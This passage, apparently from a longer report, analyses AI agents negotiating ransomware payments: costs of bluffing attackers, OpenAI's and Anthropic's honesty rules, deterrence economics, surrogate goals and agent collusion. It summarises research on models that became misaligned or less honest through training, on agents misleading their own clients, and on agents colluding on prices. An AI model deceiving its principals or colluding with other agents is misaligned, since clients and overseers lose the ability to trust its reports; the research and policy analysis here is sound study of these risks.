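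The remedy is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested it on models whose training had led some of them to identify as Adolf Hitler. With one inoculating instruction, the share of misaligned answers to ordinary questions fell from 11% to 2%, but it rose to 13% under some test prompts. When the researchers repeated the training instruction, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal state under that prompt is closer to its state during training.

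For a ransom agent, this suggests that the danger is greatest in tasks that resemble the negotiation. A model trained to tell attackers that the company has no money might behave well in general conversation but give a slanted account of the same attack in a letter to the insurer. A firm should test for this. It could give the trained agent facts that would weaken the client's insurance claim, ask it to report them, and compare its reports with those of the same model without that training.

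None of these experiments trained a model to bluff a criminal on a client's behalf, so the size of the risk can only be guessed, though it is probably smaller than for covert insecure code. The closest evidence comes from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose model became less honest when they rewarded it only for bargaining gains. When they trained buyer and seller together, the agents bargained aggressively, which favoured the seller and left the two sides with less in total than untrained agents achieved.

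Instructing an agent to bluff carries less of this risk, because instructions don't alter the model itself. The risk arises when a firm trains an agent on old negotiation chats full of bluffs, or rewards it for low ransoms, because the firm may teach the agent to lie without deciding to.

### Losing belief, and lying to the wrong person

Victims who can't pay are worse off when others falsely claim they can't. Suppose 30% of victims can't afford the attackers' minimum demand and all of them say so. If 10% of the other victims falsely claim the same, 81% of such claims are true. If half of the others do, only 46% are true, and attackers have more reason to keep pressing a clinic that can't pay.

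Lying by victims makes attackers less likely to believe later victims, but most of this harm is already done because attackers constantly hear that a victim can't pay. AI agents could make it worse. Thousands of agents built on the same model may phrase their excuses alike, and a ransomware group that had seen a few hundred could learn to spot them. Attackers might then also doubt statements that both sides need to trust, such as a report that the decryptor failed on one server.

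An agent also has to know who it is talking to. In the RansomwareHelp sting, FBI agents played the attackers. Two negotiators took part in the accounting firm's chat with LockBit, and the client didn't know about one of them. In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok warned that people who allow themselves to lie to enemies often misjudge who the enemy is.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. If an agent may lie to anyone it judges to be a criminal, they can try to persuade it that the client's lawyer is an impostor. Any permission to lie should therefore apply only in the ransom chat. But Pan and colleagues found that AI agents sometimes mislead their clients even without such permission, so a client who authorises lying to attackers should expect to need the original chat logs.

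### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic give their models different rules about people who are not their principals. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec stated that by default a model "should not mislead the user, developer, or third parties" (OpenAI, 2025). A user or developer could override this default only with an explicit instruction, such as telling the agent to claim that the company was uninsured. An instruction to "get the best price" did not give the agent permission to lie. OpenAI added that misleading others with a model's output might still break its usage policies.

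The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has five central values, one of which is honesty and transparency, meaning that the model is truthful about what it "knows, does and is uncertain about" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Users can probably still override the rule against lying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this edition similar in practice to the earlier one and noted that users can still explicitly override rules at the level where OpenAI had placed the rule against lying. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, likewise reports that most rules remain adjustable defaults.

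The 2025 edition also ranked the options for a model being pressed for confidential information. From best to worst, they are refusing, lying by omission, lying outright and revealing the secret. In a ransom chat, attackers might ask whether the victim would pay $400,000, then $500,000, then $600,000. An agent that refuses to answer all three questions reveals nothing, but one that refuses the first two and says "no" to the third has probably revealed that the victim's limit is between $500,000 and $600,000.

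Anthropic is stricter. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train its Claude models, it asks Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This includes white lies and false impressions built from true statements. When Claude negotiates for somebody, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Honesty isn't one of the constitution's absolute rules, but Anthropic describes it as close to one. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, approvingly quotes the company's wish for honesty standards "substantially higher" than those in many versions of human ethics.

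An incident-response firm that built its agent on Claude should therefore expect the agent to resist telling attackers that the client is uninsured. The agent might also resist the $5,000 concession if the purpose was to fake a limit. Neither company's rules prevent a human negotiator from writing a bluff and sending it personally. The negotiator is then responsible for the lie, and the agent does the analysis.

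### An agent that never states a falsehood

Suppose the attackers have locked the invented company's systems and ask how long it will take to rebuild. The true answer is 20 days. A bluffing agent replies that engineers have found an old offline copy and expect to finish in 14. An agent that takes the middle course and never lies replies that it won't discuss recovery and repeats its offer, giving up any leverage the bluff might have gained.

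If the attackers believed the bluff, they would think the decryptor saved the company only six days, and would put its limit at $440,000 instead of $980,000. Assume that the price settles halfway between the attackers' minimum of $300,000 and whatever they think the limit is:

| The agent's reply | What the attackers conclude | Price |
|---|---|---|
| "20 days" | The limit is $980,000 | $640,000 |
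| "We won't discuss that" | They aren't sure | $370,000 to $640,000 |
| "14 days", and they believe it | The limit is $440,000 | $370,000 |
| "14 days", and they know it is false | The limit is $980,000, and the victim lies | $640,000, plus any penalty |

Suppose attackers who catch the lie add $100,000 to the price. The bluff then saves money on average, compared with telling the truth, if they believe it more than 27% of the time. If silence would lead to a price midway through its range ($505,000), they would have to believe the bluff about 64% of the time for it to do better than silence. They are unlikely to believe it if they wiped the backups themselves, which is when the company most needs a decryptor. A bolder lie could also backfire. If the agent claimed that the company could restore everything in 10 days, the company would appear willing to pay at most $80,000, and the attackers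 might give up on a deal that the company badly needs.

Refusing to say whether backups exist can also hurt the victim. Victims with good backups gain by saying so, so attackers may conclude that a victim who won't answer has none, which would push the price towards $640,000. A firm can make a refusal less revealing by having its agent decline the question for every client. But clients with good backups would then lose a true and useful argument, and some may reasonably reject the policy.

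An honest agent can still use many of the usual bluffs if the client makes them true. If the client has approved only $320,000 so far, the agent can say so. If the directors must vote on each increase, it can say that too, and attackers would gain nothing by pressing the agent for more. This works for claims about authority and delay because the client controls both. But if the directors intend to approve more next week, a true statement meant to make attackers think otherwise is still misleading. It would comply with a rule against false statements, but perhaps not with Anthropic's rule.

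False claims about money, insurance and backups are different, since the client can't make them true by holding a vote, so an honest agent has to give them up. The loss is smallest when the attackers stole a lot of data, because those who have read the victim's files can often check such claims. It is largest when they only encrypted files and know little about the company, since a plausible lie about an empty bank account might have worked.

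If the attackers ask whether they are talking to an AI, a refusal to answer will sound like a yes, and people in the bargaining experiment described earlier offered less to opponents labelled as AI. A human negotiator who reads the agent's drafts and sends the messages under their own name can truthfully say no.

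## Could agents that refuse to pay deter extortion?

Agents that refuse to pay could deter extortion only if attackers knew about the refusal before they chose a victim and believed that nobody could reverse it. Taking away an agent's power to pay meets neither condition, because the company's directors can still pay some other way. AI also makes deterrence harder by lowering the cost of attacks, so extortion stays profitable even if only a few victims pay.

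### Why one victim's payment is a problem for others

On the first day of talks, the invented company gains $270,000 by paying $620,000 for a decryptor worth $890,000 to it. The payment also gives the attackers a reason to attack somebody else. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a deal an externality. In the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers*, Debabrata Dey compares ransom payments to pollution from a paper factory that harms fishermen downstream. He and Atanu Lahiri built a model to compare remedies, including penalties for paying and subsidies for victims.

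According to *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, refusing to pay a ransom benefits other potential victims, and so does keeping backups. The more a victim cares about those others, the less it is willing to pay.

But one refusal hardly affects the attackers. Suppose they hit 1,000 organisations and collect $400,000 from each one that pays. One extra payer raises their average income by $400 per attack, too little to change their plans, while the payer gains $270,000. Each victim can reason this way, and their combined payments keep the business going.

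A negotiating agent that is loyal to its client will reason the same way, and a good one could increase attackers' income. Suppose such agents cut the typical ransom from $400,000 to $300,000, and the lower price persuades 30% of victims to pay instead of 20%. Every client gets a better deal, but the attackers' income per attack rises from $80,000 to $90,000. The automated price calculation that Zhang and colleagues propose carries the same risk, because it shortens a victim's outage by days by getting the attacker paid sooner.

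The conflict is strongest when a client has locked systems and no backups. In data-only extortion, paying achieves so little that refusing is usually in the client's own interest anyway.

### Commitment has to come before the attack

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can gain by limiting their own options. If a shop's staff can't open the safe, a robber has less reason to threaten them, as long as he knows this before he walks in. *Conditional Recall* (2025) summarises Schelling's point, including the condition that the other side must believe the commitment will hold.

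Ransom victims have trouble meeting that condition. Before an attack, a company would like criminals to think it will never pay. Once its systems are down, paying becomes attractive, and the criminals know this. Refusing during negotiations may lower the price, but it comes too late to prevent the break-in.

A company or government could try to make refusal believable in several ways:

| Commitment | Who could get round it | Can attackers see it before they attack? |
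|---|---|---|
| Legal ban on paying | A victim willing to break the law in secret | Yes for obvious public bodies, but perhaps not for private firms |
| Insurance that excludes ransoms | The company, using its own money | Rarely, since policies are private |
| Public promise never to pay | The directors, in private | Yes, but they have no way to check it |
| Agent with no power to pay | The directors, through a payment firm | No |

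The agent is the weakest of these. Attackers who learn that it can't pay will ask for somebody who can. Its inability to pay still protects the client if attackers manipulate the agent, as an earlier section explained, but that is a separate benefit from deterrence.

Breaking a commitment not to pay also has to cost more than the deal is worth. Suppose the invented company had signed a contract to forfeit $200,000 if it ever paid a ransom. The most it would pay on the first day would drop from $890,000 to $690,000, and attackers who would accept $300,000 could lower their price. The forfeit would have to exceed $590,000 to rule out every deal, and somebody would have to find out about the payment. The same conditions apply to fines for breaking a ban on payments.

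Under Britain's planned ban on ransom payments, attackers may not be able to tell who is barred from paying. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) predicts that criminals will avoid attacks that can't earn them anything. Martin's *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026) reports that the government will notify the private infrastructure operators covered by the ban but won't publish a full list. A spokesperson didn't respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell who is covered. This mainly affects private operators, since hospitals and councils are easy to recognise. The December announcement also omitted the earlier plan to make other victims notify officials before paying.

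### How few payers keep extortion profitable

An attack is profitable on average if the share of victims who pay is higher than the cost of an attack divided by the ransom. In this invented example, the ransom is $400,000:

| Cost of one attack | Break-even payment rate | Profit if 20% pay | Profit if 5% pay | Profit if 1% pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5% | $60,000 | $0 | –$16,000 |
| $2,000, with AI | 0.5% | $78,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 |

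About one in five of Coveware's recent clients paid. Starting from that rate, three quarters of today's payers would have to refuse before the $20,000 attack stopped making money. If AI cut the cost of the attack to $2,000, 39 in 40 of them would have to refuse. A ban on payments that 1% of victims broke would deter the $20,000 attack but not the $2,000 one.

Refusing to pay may not deter attackers who can make money from an attack in other ways. If attackers could sell a refuser's data for $5,000, an attack that costs them $2,000 would be profitable even if nobody paid a ransom.

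The model leaves out the risk of arrest, which AI may not reduce. If each attack carries a 1% chance of an arrest that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid, the expected cost of an attack rises by $10,000, and the break-even rate for the cheap attack rises from 0.5% to 3%. Police work could therefore restore some of the deterrence that cheaper attacks remove.

### How attackers can respond to refusal

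Attackers may not notice a policy of refusing to pay. Many choose victims based on which networks they can get into, and the experts Martin mentions doubt that a targeted ban would influence such opportunistic choices. A program that attacks hundreds of organisations in seconds won't check whether they have announced that they refuse to pay, though its operators will eventually notice which kinds of victim never do.

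Attackers may also punish refusers. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker loses almost nothing by destroying a refuser's files, while returning them for free would make later victims doubt the threat. The attacker therefore has reason to punish even a hospital that the law forbids to pay. The hospital bears the whole loss, while others benefit from its refusal. Coveware warns that even opening a conversation is now risky, because some criminals harass the people who engage with them. Their methods include swatting, which is making a false emergency call to send armed police to an executive's home.

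Attackers may instead turn to victims who can't bear the loss. A ban on payments by large organisations would make small firms outside the ban relatively more attractive targets. Gregory's *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?* reports that the Ransomware Task Force, convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, has argued that a general US ban would currently worsen the harm, and that small firms might not survive a long disruption. Attackers shift targets like this mainly because their time is limited, so refusing would no longer send them elsewhere if AI let them attack everybody.

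A ban can therefore leave victims worse off overall, as Dey and Lahiri conclude in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* using a game-theoretic model. In a hypothetical example, criminals attack 100 organisations a year at an average cost of $1 million each, and 20 of the victims avoid a further $500,000 each by paying. A ban that everyone obeyed would raise the average cost to $1.1 million. Victims as a group would gain only if attacks fell by more than about 9%.

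### Cl0p's falling returns

Cl0p's mass thefts are the closest we have to a test of what happens when victims stop paying. By Coveware's estimates, the share of victims who paid fell from about a quarter in the Accellion campaign of 2021 to none recorded in the Cleo campaign of 2024, and stayed very low in the Oracle campaign of 2025.

Coveware says these victims had learned how little payment buys, and that paying doesn't make lawsuits much less likely either. They weren't keeping a promise to refuse. Groups that copied Cl0p's method also had trouble getting paid. Most victims of the 2024 thefts from users of the data company Snowflake didn't pay, and neither did most victims of the 2025 attacks on customer databases that Coveware largely attributes to ShinyHunters.

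Yet falling returns didn't stop Cl0p. It attacked Oracle's customers after earning little or nothing from Cleo's, and by September 2026 it was naming victims of another campaign. One possible reason is that a campaign could break even on a single payment. The flaw that Cl0p used against Accellion's customers reportedly traded for a few hundred thousand dollars, and Coveware thinks the campaign earned tens of millions. If a similar flaw cost $300,000, one payment of $400,000 would cover it. Coveware counts only its own cases, so it could easily miss one payer among several hundred victims.

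### Coinbase's bounty

In 2025 criminals bribed customer-support workers to copy customer records from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, then demanded $20 million. Coinbase publicly refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. In *Pay to Play*, a talk for the training organisation SANS, Bromiley (2025) uses the case as an example of turning a demand against the extortionists.

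The bounty gives accomplices a reason to inform on each other, which matters because the crime depended on bribed insiders. It also raises the risk of arrest for future attackers, whether or not they believe that Coinbase will refuse the next demand.

Few victims could do what Coinbase did. The company told investors to expect costs of $180 million to $400 million, including repayments to customers the criminals had tricked. Its systems were still running, so it could refuse to pay without an outage. One case also can't show whether the bounty deterred anyone.

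### Payment bans in American states

North Carolina and Florida have banned ransom payments by public bodies, but the effect on attacks is unclear. In The Record's *An inside look into states efforts to ban govt ransomware payments*, a North Carolina official said the law discourages criminals from targeting the state's public sector. Researchers interviewed by Government Technology argued that such laws won't reduce attacks. CPO Magazine found very few real test cases. Neither view is based on measured results, since the official has an interest in defending the law and the researchers were making predictions.

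North Carolina's ban covers schools and the state university, while Florida's excludes educational institutions, according to StateScoop. Researchers could therefore compare attacks on Florida's councils with attacks on its schools, before and after the ban. They would need reports from victims, because leak sites can list more victims when fewer pay, even if attacks don't increase.

### What kidnapping shows

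Kidnap ransoms have a longer record than ransomware payments. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they gave in to terrorists. Kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

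Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, is much less sure that announcing a refusal works. RAND, the research organisation he advises, began studying the question in the 1970s and found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later kidnappings. Kidnappers may not know about the American policy, may not believe it, or may want publicity more than money. They had reason to doubt it because the United States secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon, and American families have always been able to pay privately. Jenkins concludes that kidnappings decline mainly when kidnappers face capture and stiff penalties.

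These findings are compatible, because payments can encourage crime even if a government's promise not to pay does little to prevent it. Ransomware criminals mostly want money, so refusal should matter more to them than to terrorists, but they have the same reasons to doubt a promise not to pay.

Italy tried a stronger commitment with a 1991 law that let the authorities freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's close family so that the family couldn't pay. Kidnappings nearly disappeared, but most of the fall came before the law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, counted an average of 46 a year from 1974 to 1984 and ten a year over the following decade. They attribute the decline partly to the law and partly to political pressure and the conduct of the police.

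In one of their cases, the commitment not to pay came too late to deter the kidnapping. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in January 1988. His family paid one billion lire that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded more. A magistrate froze the relatives' bank accounts, though the law did not yet provide for this. Casella remained captive until he freed himself in January 1990. The freeze may still have discouraged later kidnappings.

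### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

Researchers on conflict between AI systems have proposed limiting the damage from refused threats by giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to make threats target something its owner doesn't care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraudulent company that threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. If the owner's agent cared as much about the company burning its own money as about the rumours, the company could threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent then refused, the company would burn the money and the restaurant would be unharmed.

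The researchers tested whether a language model could be made to react to both kinds of threat in the same way. They wrote 101 scenarios and tried four methods:

- a prompt explaining the surrogate goal
- further training on examples
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a harmless threat, rewrites it as the equivalent real one and then answers the rewritten version
- the same procedure, with a model trained to do the rewriting

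The three-step procedure runs each step separately, so the input to the model that answers doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless. That information might make the model refuse more readily.

Training and the three-step procedure both produced responses close to the models' normal responses to real threats, while the plain prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations where money might burn, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 and tested only the agent that received the threat, so they don't show whether a threatener would switch to the harmless version.

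In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to prevent this. An agent negotiating a ransom must be able to tell which threats matter to its client.

Extortionists would have little reason to threaten a substitute instead of what the victim actually values. Suppose a victim's agent had a surrogate goal and cared as much about keeping a meaningless file private as about protecting customers' records. Publishing the real records would be no harder for the attackers, and it would frighten future victims. The threat must also persuade any director who has to approve the ransom, and the director would see that publishing the meaningless file does no harm. Human approval protects the client from a manipulated agent, but it would also make the surrogate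 goal unbelievable. Much of the harm also comes before any bargaining when attackers have already locked a company's systems.

Even a surrogate goal that worked wouldn't deter extortion, because the agent is meant to give in as often as before. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as an advantage over a policy of never giving in. The threatener loses nothing, so it has no reason to resist the arrangement. For other potential victims, the arrangement means attackers' income stays the same.

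### Agents that can show they are bound

Software could in principle make commitments easier to check. Liang and Xu suggest that a cap on an agent's negotiating rounds, or a program that blocks bad deals, could act as a credible commitment. They propose studying this but haven't tested it.

In a more ambitious version, agents read each other's programs before they act. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that language models can write programs that read an opponent's code and adapt to it. But *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which reading opponents' code proved so fragile that the best entrants ignored it. According to *Conditional Recall*, the method also struggles when an owner can hide part of the code or change it after the inspection. An extortionist inside a victim's network might be able to read the agent's settings, but by then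 it is too late to deter the attack.

Binding contracts have done better in tests. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board by spending coloured chips, some of which only the other player held. Contracts agreed before play could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. The game enforced these contracts, but no court will enforce a criminal's promise. A company could still sign a binding contract with its insurer or other potential victims.

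Threats between agents are a newer subject. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe *Inter-Agent Influence* as the first systematic study of its kind. In the study, agents that made threats while bargaining over a meeting time lost most of their gains to failed negotiations. Real extortionists also lose deals by pushing too hard, but they can spread the loss over many victims.

### One model acting for many victims

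If one firm's agent handled a large share of ransom cases, the firm could consider the harm that each payment does to other victims. Suppose it refused to pay on behalf of a quarter of all victims, while 20% of the rest still paid. The overall payment rate would fall to 15%, and an attack with a $400,000 ransom would still bring in $60,000 on average. That is far more than either attack in the earlier example costs, so attackers who couldn't recognise the firm's clients would keep attacking.

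If attackers could recognise the firm's clients, the clients might benefit as a group, but the firm would have to let some of them suffer to protect the rest. That would be disloyal unless the clients had agreed to it beforehand. A shared fund to cover the losses from refusing could make such an agreement fairer. Suppose 1,000 companies join, attackers hit 2% of them a year, and a fifth of those victims would otherwise have paid. If each of those four loses $270,000 by refusing, as the invented company would, the fund needs $1.08 million a year, or $1,080 per member. The fund would have to work out who would have paid, and members might spend less on backups.

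Separate agents are unlikely to start refusing ransoms together without an agreement. The closest evidence comes from simulated markets, where agents sometimes learn to keep prices high without discussing it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), this kind of collusion raised prices 22% above the competitive level, but only 7% when the agents had different information. Ransom victims know even less about each other, since most payments are secret. Running the same model may not help agents coordinate much. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing language models doesn't reliably disrupt collusion, and that being alike doesn't make two copies of a model collude more strongly.

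The same model could also end up on both sides of a ransom chat if criminals and victims rent it from the same developer. Experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues and by Wyse and colleagues had copies of one model bargain with each other, but over sales and coloured chips. A quick agreement is usually a success in those settings, but between a victim and an extortionist it means a ransom that other organisations will help to pay for. None of these experiments counted losses to anyone outside the deal.
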